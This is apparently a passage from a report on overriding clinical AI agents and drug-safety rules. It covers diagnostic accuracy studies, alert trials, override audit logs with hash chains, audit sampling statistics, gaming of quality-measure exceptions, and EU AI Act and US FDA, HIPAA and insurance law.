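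The American Medical Informatics Association argues in its *Proposed Policy Positions* that "clinician checks output" is not enough oversight, because a clinician has limited information during an encounter and no training in how the software works. It wants hospitals to monitor the tools continuously and share accountability.

### When the AI is the better judge

All of this assumes that the danger is clinicians accepting bad advice. If the AI is usually right and the clinician is often wrong, more overriding makes care worse.

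In a 2024 study of 50 physicians by Goh and colleagues, those who used an AI model scored a median of 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the same cases, the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Physicians who used the model may have gained so little because some rejected correct answers and others asked poor questions.

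The gap has since grown. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its system MAI-DxO, which Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, describes as simulating a panel of clinical experts. The system starts with limited information about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests until it settles on a diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) gives these results:

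| Cases | MAI-DxO correct | Generalist physicians correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians in the first row could use textbooks and search the internet. Without references they got 22%, according to the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). The report also cites TechCrunch's objection that in a real hospital, specialists or a team would handle the hardest cases. The objection is fair for the first row but weaker for the second, since generalists see many typical emergencies.

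A little algebra shows how good a reviewer has to be. Let $a$ be the AI's accuracy, $f$ the share of its wrong answers that the physician corrects, and $s$ the share of its right answers that the physician spoils. Accuracy after review is

$$a(1 - s) + (1 - a)f$$

which is higher than $a$ only if

$$\frac{f}{s} > \frac{a}{1 - a}$$

For $a = 0.83$, the right side is about 4.9. Out of 100 cases, the AI gets 83 right and 17 wrong. A physician who corrects five of the 17 wrong answers but changes eight of the 83 right answers to wrong ones lowers the total to 80, despite correcting nearly a third of the errors. The reviewers of Google's g-AMIE may have had this problem, as their edits made its diagnoses worse more often than better.

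However, a physician who is right in only 36% of cases can still improve on an AI that is right in 83%, by overriding it only when they have information it lacks, such as that the patient stopped a drug last week without telling the clinic. Recognizing those cases is difficult. The formula also treats all errors as equally harmful.

These results are strong evidence that an AI can work out what is wrong with a patient, including which facts are missing and which test would supply them. If an agent of this quality concludes that the patient on warfarin has Pneumocystis pneumonia, a generalist should hesitate before overruling it. The results are weaker evidence about what to do with a blocked order, because each benchmark case had an expected diagnosis to score against. Nobody had to decide how much bleeding risk to accept for the better antibiotic, or whether a hospital's rule was meant to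 cover such a patient. Such decisions have no predetermined answer and depend partly on what the patient wants. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients.

The study is therefore much more relevant to overriding an agent's recommendation than to overriding a rule. The physician could reasonably defer to the agent about the diagnosis and still make the decision about the warfarin rule without the agent.

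### Fewer and better blocks

Hospitals can make each block more likely to deserve attention. Nine Dutch intensive care units tested this in a randomised trial that *The Lancet* published in January 2024. The new system alerted clinicians only to drug combinations considered high risk in intensive care. The units switched to it one after another, in random order, so the researchers could compare patients before and after each switch while allowing for changes over time.

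Among 9,887 patients, staff gave 35.6 high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug administrations before the switch and 26.2 after it. After adjustment for differences between units and patients, the reduction was 12% (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%). Healthcare Purchasing News' *Tailored Computerized Decision Support Systems Improve Outcomes for ICU Patients, Study Suggests* (2024) reports that monitoring also improved when staff could not avoid a combination, and that patients spent less time in intensive care. The improvement in monitoring is the most relevant result for the antibiotic order.

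This is probably the best evidence for any remedy, but only five of the nine units had interaction alerts before the trial, so some of the benefit may have come from having alerts at all and not from having fewer. The main measure also counted every high-risk combination as bad, including any that a patient needed, much as the hard-stop trial in Philadelphia did. Zheng and colleagues cite the nine-unit trial as support for alerts tailored to each patient's history, but the units tested a simpler approach, a list of alerts tailored to intensive care.

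Sometimes one rule produces a large share of the alerts. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* found that 49.8% of 38,409 "very severe" alerts at a large teaching hospital concerned one pairing of two types of blood thinner. One cause of false alerts there was the screening interval, the period within which the software treats two drugs as given together. If the interval is too long, switching a patient from one blood thinner to another triggers the alert. *The Impact of Customized Screening Intervals* (2024) describes an attempt at University Hospitals Leuven to reduce such alerts by setting intervals to suit the drugs.

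Other hospitals make certain alerts harder to override. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that a hospital's mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, its warnings 54.2% and its reminders 1%. But the mandatory figure measures compliance, so a mandatory alert that wrongly blocked an antibiotic would also count toward it.

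A newer idea is to have software learn which alerts each prescriber dismisses and then hide them. In the example of 1,000 blocks, this would remove many of the 860 that clinicians rightly overrode. It would also tend to remove the 40 they wrongly overrode, because the software learns from what clinicians did, whether or not they were right.

### Deciding first, and second readers

There is only poor evidence for the attractive idea that physicians are harder to mislead if they form a view before seeing the AI's answer. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases alone and then again on the same day with help from a model. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), 185 medical students did a similar exercise and were more accurate with the AI. Neither study had a comparison group that saw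 the AI's answer first, so they can't show that the order made any difference. Some of the improvement may also come from looking at a case twice.

Deciding first could even backfire, because people grow attached to an answer once they have committed to it. A physician who is wrong may then reject correct advice, which is the same problem that comes with a more accurate AI. It still seems worth trying for a blocked order, because it is easy to set up. The override screen could show the patient's record and ask how the physician would treat the pneumonia before it shows what the agent ordered.

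The remaining option is a second reader, and hospitals already have pharmacists who can do this. At the teaching hospital with the 38,409 alerts, prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in 3.2% of cases, and prescribers accepted 79.2% of those recommendations, so about one review in 40 changed a patient's treatment. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious those cases were, but the acceptance rate is impressive given how often prescribers dismissed the software's alerts. Presumably they accepted more of the pharmacists' advice because the pharmacists had already filtered out the trivial alerts.

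Other AI models can also act as second readers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this with 72 physicians trained in AI and six cases. ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light, based on the average judgement of three models from different families. The second group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

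The trial can't show which of the two cues produced the benefit, and there is reason to expect a smaller benefit in practice. The researchers planted the errors themselves, so the three other models had no particular tendency to make the same ones. Models tend to share the mistakes they make naturally. If the record leaves out the patient's stomach bleed, all four models will miss it and the light will be green. A pharmacist who phones the ward or asks the patient might find out about it.

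## How overrides are recorded, audited and fed back into the rules

When a physician overrides the agent, the software has to save which rule blocked the order, what the agent had read and what the physician saw on the screen. Six months later, a reviewer who never met the patient may have to work out why the physician released the antibiotic. The chart will show that the patient took both drugs, but it probably won't contain these details, and the hospital may have rewritten the rule and replaced the model by then.

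### What the record must contain

Zheng and colleagues want every decision by a clinical agent to produce a file that an auditor can replay. It would contain the rules in force, the records and searches behind each claim, the model's outputs, the points where a rule fired, and any overrides. Kumar and Jha want each enforcement decision to trace back to a specific version of a rule and to whoever is responsible for it. An entry for the warfarin case could look like this, with made-up details:

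| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Proposed action | Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, 5 mg of trimethoprim per kg intravenously every 8 hours for 21 days |
| Rule and version | `no_tmp_smx_with_warfarin`, version 3, owned by the drug safety committee |
| What the agent retrieved | Medication list, INR of 2.4 from that morning, chest scan report, two clinic notes |
| What the physician saw | The INR, the warfarin dose, the scan report, "no bleeding recorded", three other drugs |
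| Model version | Name and version of the model, and version of the agent's instructions |
| Decision and reason | Override: "Probable Pneumocystis, other drugs second choice. Warfarin cut to 4 mg, INR on day 3" |
| Signer | The physician on duty, identified by badge and PIN |
| Time | Block at 14:05, screen opened at 14:19, signature at 14:26 |
| Scope and expiry | This patient, drug and episode of pneumonia, until day 21 |
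| Later outcome | INR 3.4 on day 3, then 2 to 3 from day 6; no bleeding by day 35 |

The agent's inputs and what the physician saw need separate fields because they may differ. Suppose a reviewer finds a mention of an old stomach bleed in a clinic note. If the agent never retrieved that note, the hospital should fix the search, but if the agent had the note and the physician's screen left it out, the hospital should fix the screen. The version number also protects the physician, since a reviewer should judge the decision against version 3 even if version 4 has different conditions.

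The outcome is recorded weeks later, as a new entry linked to the first. In *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement*, Kirchhoff, Berns and colleagues (2026) argue for a minimum log that connects what the AI showed, what the clinician did and what happened to the patient. They warn that distant outcomes, such as deaths, are much harder to attribute to the software than near ones, such as the time to a decision. A high INR on day 3 is probably due to the antibiotic, while a bleed on day 30 could have several causes.

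Software can fill in most of these fields, but the clinician has to supply the reason. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022) covers more than four million overridden alerts at two Saudi hospitals. Staff selected no reason for 37.7% of them and chose "physician approved override", which explains nothing, for another 43.3%. They typed their own text in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those entries were meaningless characters such as "CCCC". A hospital that requires a reason will learn little from the entries unless someone reads them and responds.

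### Standard formats for the record

FHIR, a health-data format published by the standards organisation HL7, has two record types that suit overrides. According to HL7's *Resource AuditEvent*, an AuditEvent describes who did what, where, when and why, and servers should generally refuse to change or delete one. A Provenance record describes how a piece of data came to be in its present state. In the warfarin case, the block, the opening of the screen and the signature would each produce an AuditEvent. The released order would have a Provenance record that names the agent as author and the physician as the person who checked it.

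HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a guide still in trial use, requires a short label on all data that AI has influenced. The label doesn't show how much the AI contributed or whether a clinician reviewed the result. Those details go in a Provenance record, along with the AI system's version, its prompts and the patient data it received. The guide makes this record optional, so a hospital could comply fully and still have only a label on the antibiotic order. The hospital should therefore require the full record for every order that a clinician releases past a block.

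The physician's reason also belongs in the chart, because AuditEvents are for security and records staff and clinicians would not normally see them. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) found that some override reasons deferred to another person, although other users often can't see the reasons. If the physician writes "pharmacist to check INR" in a field that no pharmacist reads, the INR may go unchecked.

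### How a hash chain exposes changes

Zheng and colleagues list, as one threat to clinical agents, a person editing the log to justify a decision already made. Someone may be tempted to do this after a patient is harmed. A hash chain makes such edits detectable.

A hash function computes a short fingerprint from a text, like the one that ties the physician's signature to a single order. Nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same fingerprint. In a chain, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the one before it:

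$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the text of entry $i$, $h_{i-1}$ is the previous fingerprint, $H$ is the hash function, and the double bar means joining the two texts. Three entries from the warfarin case could give this chain, shown with invented fingerprints that are much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | Fingerprint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Rule blocks the antibiotic | 0000 | 7c1e |
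| 2 | Physician overrides, INR test due on day 3 | 7c1e | b352 |
| 3 | INR on day 3 is 3.4 | b352 | 19fa |

Suppose somebody later adds "patient warned about bleeding" to entry 2. An auditor would check the log as follows:

1. The auditor computes the fingerprint of entry 1 from "0000" and its text. The result is 7c1e, which matches.
2. The auditor computes the fingerprint of entry 2 from 7c1e and the altered text. The result is e08d, but the log has b352, so someone has changed the entry.
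3. A more careful forger would have replaced b352 with e08d and then recomputed entry 3, giving 44b7. The whole chain would now be consistent.
4. To catch this, the auditor compares the last fingerprint with a signed copy that an outside party has held since day 3. That copy is 19fa, so the log has changed since then.

The chain therefore gives little protection against someone who controls the whole log unless an outside party regularly receives the latest fingerprint. Zheng and colleagues call for signed checkpoints of this kind. Someone with full control can still rewrite or delete entries made after the last checkpoint, so hourly checkpoints leave at most an hour of entries exposed.

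A hash chain can't show that the physician's reason was true. If the physician wrote "no recent bleeding" without checking, the chain preserves the false statement. It also can't reveal an event nobody logged. HL7's approach helps with missing events because the application and the server are both supposed to record the same event. If the server has a record of releasing the antibiotic but the override screen has no matching signature, somebody should investigate.

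### Which overrides to read, and who judges them

No hospital can study every override closely, but it should read some kinds in full:

- overrides of rules that guard against death or lasting injury, including the warfarin rule
- overrides that preceded an injury
- overrides with no authorised signer or no reason, which Zheng and colleagues count as agent failures
- all overrides in the first weeks of a new rule or a new version of the agent, much as Utah's prescription trial starts with closer review and relaxes it in phases

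Reviewers can take a random sample of the overrides they did not choose for review, and should add blocks that clinicians followed. They should keep the random cases separate from the ones they chose, because including overrides chosen because they preceded injuries would make the overall error rate look far too high.

The judges should be people who neither signed the override nor wrote the rule. A pharmacist and a physician from another department would be well suited to judge the antibiotic override. They should first see only what the overriding physician could have known at the time, and learn the outcome afterwards, because a decision looks worse to someone who knows that the patient bled.

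Override audits also need a written standard for what counts as a justified decision. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a 2026 trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 encounters in which a language model had raised a red alert about a clinician's documented work. The panel rated the model's output as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 91.8% of encounters, but judged the clinician's decision justified in only 28.4%. Clinicians had completely ignored the advice in 232 encounters, so in at least 484 of the 716 decisions the panel did not find justified, the clinician had followed the advice fully or in part. The 28.4% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the panel meant by "justified".

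Two judges should work separately at first, since a second judge who has seen the first verdict may simply accept it. Suppose they review 100 overrides. Both approve 80, both reject 6, and they disagree about 14. They agree on 86%, which sounds good, but they would often agree by chance because both approve most cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If one judge approves 88 cases and the other 86, then $p_e = 0.88 \times 0.86 + 0.12 \times 0.14 \approx 0.77$, and kappa is about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

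The judges can discuss the 14 disputed cases and send any they can't settle to a third person, but the hospital should keep the original verdicts. If most of the disputes are about how recent a bleed must be to rule out the antibiotic, the committee has found a gap in its policy.

### How many to sample

Suppose that 1% of a hospital's overrides contain some fault, such as a missing INR test. The chance that one randomly chosen override is free of the fault is 0.99, and the chance that $n$ of them all are is $0.99^n$. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fault, the reviewers need

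$$1 - 0.99^n \geq 0.95 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

so they must read 299.

The same reasoning works in reverse. If reviewers read $n$ cases and find no fault, the highest fault rate $p$ that is still plausible at the 95% level satisfies $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

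| Cases read without finding a fault | Upper bound on the fault rate |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

These figures assume that reviewers recognise every fault they see. If they miss one in five, they need 373 cases instead of 299. A small hospital with only 400 overrides in total, four of them faulty, would need 211 cases if reviewers missed no faults.

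A random sample is also a poor way to check a rule that rarely fires. If one override in 500 concerns warfarin and this antibiotic, a sample of 299 will more likely than not contain none of them. This is another reason to read every override of that kind.

### What override comments reveal

The best evidence that override records are worth reading comes from Partners HealthCare in Boston. After a student there noticed that some comments on alerts were angry, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues studied the comments systematically in *Cranky comments* (2019). Of 282 rules that triggered alerts between May 2015 and March 2017, 120 had at least ten comments each, for a total of 36,369. The researchers read up to 50 comments per rule and compared them with patients' charts and the rule's logic.

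They classed 62 of the 120 rules as broken, meaning the rule had fired at least once when, by its stated logic, it shouldn't have. Another 13 worked as written but didn't account for something important in the chart. Together these 75 make up 27% of all active rules. One rule was supposed to warn when a patient on digoxin, a heart drug, had low potassium or no recent potassium test. It also fired when the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" in place of a number. Fixing this cut the alerts from 977 a week to 474. Another rule called for blood tests in patients on cyclosporine, and clinicians objected that their patients were using it as eye drops.

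A rule counted as broken if it misfired even once, so the 27% doesn't mean that a quarter of the rules were useless. But nobody checked the 162 rules with fewer than ten comments, and some of those were probably faulty too. The comments are especially valuable for finding rules that have been wrong since their first day, because monitoring for sudden changes in the number of alerts will never catch them.

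Counting comments didn't help find the faulty rules. Only eight of the 20 rules with the highest comment rates were faulty, fewer than expected by chance. Ranking rules by the share of comments with irritated words or punctuation found 16 faulty rules in the top 20, and a simple machine learning classifier found 17. Aaron and colleagues dropped the classifier because the comments averaged 25 characters, so staff could read them all. The rules team now gets a daily email of every comment, with the irritated ones highlighted.

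Language models could do this reading at larger hospitals. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) tested generative AI on summarising a year of alert comments at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. A summary helps find common complaints, but it may omit a lone report of a rare, dangerous fault. Zheng and colleagues' requirement that every claim in a summary link to its source records would help, because a reviewer could open the original comments.

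Many override comments are about problems other than a faulty rule, and rewriting a drug rule would not fix them. Some of the 98 comments in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* left the decision to another physician or complained about disruption to the visit. Related machine learning work at Vanderbilt also found that clinicians were dismissing some alerts because of problems with workflow, education or staffing (VUMC News, *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams*, 2024). *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use of automated dispensing*, a review of drug cabinets, links overrides to queues and to confusion about which overrides the hospital permits.

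### When exceptions affect pay

Doctors also record exceptions to quality measures, for example when a patient can't tolerate a recommended drug. In a study published in 2010, Persell and colleagues had other physicians review such exceptions at an internal medicine practice in Chicago. The reviewers judged about 94% of the medical exceptions appropriate and 3% inappropriate, and were unsure about the rest. Allowing "unsure" as a verdict was sensible because a forced choice would have hidden the difficult cases. This suggests that doctors can use an open-ended exception honestly, at least in one practice where they know colleagues will check.

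General practices in the UK had more reason to cheat, because from 2004 the National Health Service paid them partly by the share of eligible patients who met targets. Practices could exclude unsuitable patients through "exception reporting". Suppose full payment requires 70% of patients to have controlled blood pressure, and 66 of a practice's 100 patients do. If the practice excludes six of the 34 who don't, its score rises to 66 out of 94, or 70.2%, without any change in treatment.

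Doran and colleagues reported in 2008 that English practices had excluded a median of 5.3% of patients, and found little evidence of widespread gaming. Gravelle, Sutton and Ma (2010) studied differences between and within practices and concluded that the patterns of exclusions suggested gaming. Both could be right, because a low average can hide practices that exclude a few extra patients when they are just short of a target. An auditor should therefore look at exceptions near a payment threshold as well as the overall rate.

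If a hospital rewards physicians for low override rates, it should expect some to avoid overrides even when patients need them. A physician whose antibiotic order is blocked could cancel it and choose a weaker drug, which would lower the physician's override rate but harm the patient.

### When overrides should change a rule

Repeated overrides are a reason to consider a written exception, but the exception makes sense only if clinicians keep giving the same reason, reviewers agree with their decisions, and a program can reliably read the fact on which the reason depends. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) examines a promising candidate, using records that a patient has tolerated a drug to identify false alerts. Clinicians at the study's site overrode 98.9% of 101,492 drug allergy alerts in 2023.

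Suppose a year's review of the warfarin rule finds 30 overrides for confirmed Pneumocystis pneumonia, all approved and none followed by a serious bleed. By the earlier calculation, the true rate of serious bleeding could still be as high as 9.5%, so the committee should not treat the combination as safe. It could write an exception that removes the phone call or the typed reason but still requires a lower warfarin dose and an INR test.

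Before adopting the exception, the committee should run it on past cases. Zheng and colleagues propose testing coded guidelines this way, to measure how often each version wrongly refuses or wrongly permits an order. The test must include cases in which clinicians accepted the block. If three of those patients had Pneumocystis and a recent stomach bleed, the new version would have released the antibiotic for all three, and the committee would know to add a condition on bleeding. Once approved, the exception gets a new version number, an owner and a review date.

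Sometimes overrides increase because medical practice has changed while a rule has stayed the same. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 interruptive alerts at the Mayo Clinic, excluding those for drug interactions and allergies. Eleven of them produced nearly half of all overrides. One alert warned that a patient's isolation precautions didn't match the infection, and its overrides rose sharply in April 2023. Engineers found no error in the alert's logic and no recent change to it.

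A dashboard could show when the overrides rose but not why, so the hospital had to interview the staff making them, and it found two reasons. The clinic had just ended universal masking for COVID-19, and the alert went to bedside nurses who considered the matter a job for infection control. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended sending the alert silently to infection control staff instead.

### Why rules should not learn from overrides alone

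Adjusting the rules automatically would be quicker, but software that hides whatever clinicians dismiss can also hide warranted alerts. In the allergy study, clinicians overrode alerts about life-threatening reactions almost as often as other alerts (98.5% versus 98.9%).

Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, propose a more careful method. They work for a company, Altitude, and have not yet published a validation. Their framework concerns overrides of an AI's recommendations, which it sorts by cause:

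| Cause of the override | What to change |
| --- | --- |
| The clinician knows something that the record lacks | The data the system collects |
| The clinician has the same facts and disagrees | The recommendation |
| The clinician agrees but lacks time or staff | Neither the recommendation nor the data |
| A local protocol takes priority | The system's knowledge of local protocols |
| The clinician lacks the skill or confidence to act | Support for the clinician |

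The last cause can mislead a system that merely counts overrides. In one of their examples, 35 of 50 primary care clinicians decline to start a recommended heart failure drug because they have little experience with it. A simple system would conclude that the drug is a bad idea and stop suggesting it, which Singh and colleagues call suppression bias. They would give each clinician a weight that increases with estimated skill, $\kappa$ (unrelated to Cohen's kappa):

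$$\beta(\kappa) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \kappa$$

Treating the weights as votes gives a rough idea of the effect. With $\beta_0 = 0.1$ and $\beta_1 = 1$, the 35 clinicians with a skill of 0.2 each have weight 0.3, for a total of 10.5. The other 15, with a skill of 0.9, each have weight 1, for a total of 15, so the recommendation stands.

Skill is hard to estimate. The system partly infers it from how well its current model predicts a clinician's choices, so a clinician who is right when the model is wrong may count as unskilled. Singh and colleagues recognise this circularity and would reject a model if the actions it ranks highest are associated with worse patient outcomes. That check requires careful causal analysis, because patients whose clinicians override the system are often already sicker. Weighting by skill can also amplify a mistake that the experts share.

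They describe another failure that applies to written rules. Once a system stops making a recommendation, nobody can override that recommendation, so the system gets no evidence if dropping it was a mistake. Likewise, if the hospital adopts the Pneumocystis exception, physicians will no longer have to explain why they gave the antibiotic with warfarin. The committee should therefore keep sampling orders allowed under the exception and checking those patients for bleeding.

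## What the law requires and who is liable

Most of the safeguards described so far are optional for hospitals, but the law requires some of them. The European Union will require providers and hospitals to ensure that people can override high-risk AI systems. The United States has no such general duty and relies on device regulation, privacy rules, insurance law and lawsuits, each of which covers part of the problem.

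### The EU's override duty

The EU AI Act divides duties between the company that provides a system and the hospital that uses it. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's official text as amended in July 2026, sets out the provider's design duties. The design must let the people overseeing the system understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias and stop the system safely. It must also let them "disregard, override or reverse" the output in any particular situation.

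The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A nurse who watches an agent but can't cancel its orders would not have the necessary authority. The hospital must also report serious incidents, suspend a system it has reason to think unsafe, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. That minimum is too short for auditing overrides, since a malpractice claim may arrive years after the patient was harmed.

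Article 14 covers the AI system's own output. A physician who drops an antibiotic that the agent proposed is overriding it in the Act's sense, but one who releases an antibiotic that the warfarin rule blocked probably is not, because the hospital wrote that rule and the Act does not count software that only executes human-written rules as AI. A hospital could therefore comply with Article 14 and still give its physicians no way to bypass the block. This might change if a vendor sold the agent and its rule engine as one product, since the block would then arguably be part of the product's output.

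### Which medical systems, and from when

Under the EU AI Act, medical AI counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and if an independent assessor, called a notified body, must approve it. A lawyer quoted in RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* says this covers roughly Class IIa, the second-lowest of the main risk classes, and above. An agent that recommends drugs would normally fall in that range.

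Opinions differ on whether software in the lowest device class, Class I, counts as high-risk. MDCG (2025), guidance from a group of EU and national device regulators, treats ordinary Class I devices as outside the high-risk category, but the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* argues that manufacturers can't use self-certification to avoid that category. The table in the MDCG guidance also leaves out devices that a hospital makes for its own use, so a hospital that built its own prescribing agent might avoid duties that would apply to a purchased one.

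EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules in 2026. The dates below come from the amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Date | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 27 July 2026 | The amending regulation enters into force |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which duties it will limit where device law protects patients equally well |
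| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as emergency patient triage |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to AI in medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

As of December 2026, neither article binds hospitals yet. An agent on the market before the rules start to apply will be exempt until its design changes significantly, unless it is intended for public authorities. This exception could be hard to apply, because vendors often replace the language model inside a product, and a new model may or may not count as a significant change.

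The delay arose because technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the standards for high-risk systems. *The EU AI Act*, by Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), cites a survey in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt prepared. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

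The duties could still change before 2028. MedTech Europe, a trade association, wanted AI requirements for devices to come only through device law (*AI Act deal lands*, 2026). Health Action International objected in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that moving devices out of the Act's main regime would leave them with a high-risk label but no meaningful high-risk obligations. Lawmakers kept devices in the main regime. However, a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would make device law the primary framework, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*.

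### The American test for decision support

In the United States, the main question is whether software is a medical device at all. Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition in 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on that exclusion. The guidance is not binding, but the four conditions it explains come from the statute. According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), software stays outside device regulation only if it meets all of them:

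1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory instruments or sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a lab result or a guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

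An agent could meet the first condition if it read a radiologist's report of the patient's pneumonia, but not if it analysed the scan itself. Recommending a single drug used to be a problem under the third condition. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotic use.

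Drug-interaction alerts typically meet the third condition too, according to the CITI Program, a research-training organization. A hard stop less clearly meets it, because software that a physician can't overrule seems to direct the decision rather than support it. An override path may therefore help a vendor keep its product outside device regulation. An agent that files orders without waiting for a physician would be very hard to describe as supporting a decision.

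The fourth condition is the closest American counterpart to the EU's oversight duty, but it concerns what the software is designed to allow. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends meeting it by disclosing the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs and a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm. A vendor can disclose all of this and the physician may still sign off without reading it.

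Software that supports urgent decisions may fail the condition even if its disclosure is good. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that, in the FDA's view, a professional may be unable to review a recommendation independently when the decision is time-critical. The agency has not defined "time-critical". A treatment recommendation for severe Pneumocystis pneumonia could plausibly qualify, while advice about next month's warfarin dose would not.

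Covington also notes that the guidance does not address AI specifically. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for comments. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the FDA's approach rates a device on two scales, how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The Chamber, a business lobby, supports the idea but wants it refined. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that the agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year.

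### Privacy rules on access and logs

HIPAA, the main US federal health-privacy law, also affects overrides. Its Security Rule requires hospitals to have a procedure for reaching electronic records in an emergency, and many meet this requirement with break-glass access. Hospitals must also give each user a unique identifier, log activity in systems that hold patient data, and review those logs regularly.

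These requirements would help an investigator find out who opened the warfarin patient's chart and when. They don't oblige a hospital to record why a physician released the antibiotic, which version of the rule blocked it or what the agent had read, so an audit log could be lawful but useless for judging the override.

### Who decides what is medically necessary

Insurance is where American law most clearly requires a person to interpret a vague term. Insurers generally pay only for care that is "medically necessary", and Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65, covers what is "reasonable and necessary". A program can check whether a request includes a diagnosis code, but it can't settle whether a particular patient needs another week in a nursing home.

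Private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans must decide whether care is medically necessary based on the individual's circumstances, including medical history, clinical notes and the physician's recommendations. Before a plan denies care as unnecessary, a physician or other health professional with relevant expertise must review the case. In February 2024 CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, explained that a plan may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need nursing care, but may not end coverage based on the prediction alone. If the algorithm predicts 17 days and the patient still can't walk safely on day 17, the plan must consider the patient's condition.

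California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies a similar principle to state-regulated insurers. An AI tool must consider the patient's own clinical circumstances and may not rely solely on group data. Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Penn LDI, a health-policy institute, calls this a prohibition on using AI to deny coverage, though the law still allows AI in the review process. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas have also passed laws restricting automated denials, though the wording differs. State insurance laws generally don't apply to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, so many Americans get no protection from these laws.

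These laws mostly concern refusals and leave insurers free to automate approvals. The focus on refusals makes sense for protecting access to care, since a wrong refusal can leave a patient untreated. But a wrong approval can also expose a patient to a useless operation.

Medicare is testing AI-assisted review in its traditional programme, which had required little prior authorisation. The WISeR trial began in six states in January 2026 and is due to run for six years. It covers selected services that CMS considers vulnerable to waste, such as skin substitutes and knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis. Technology companies review the requests, and a licensed clinician must confirm any refusal. The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, so they have a reason to refuse too often. CMS tries to counter this with audits and by adjusting payments for quality, but the clinician who confirms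 a refusal still works for a company that profits from it.

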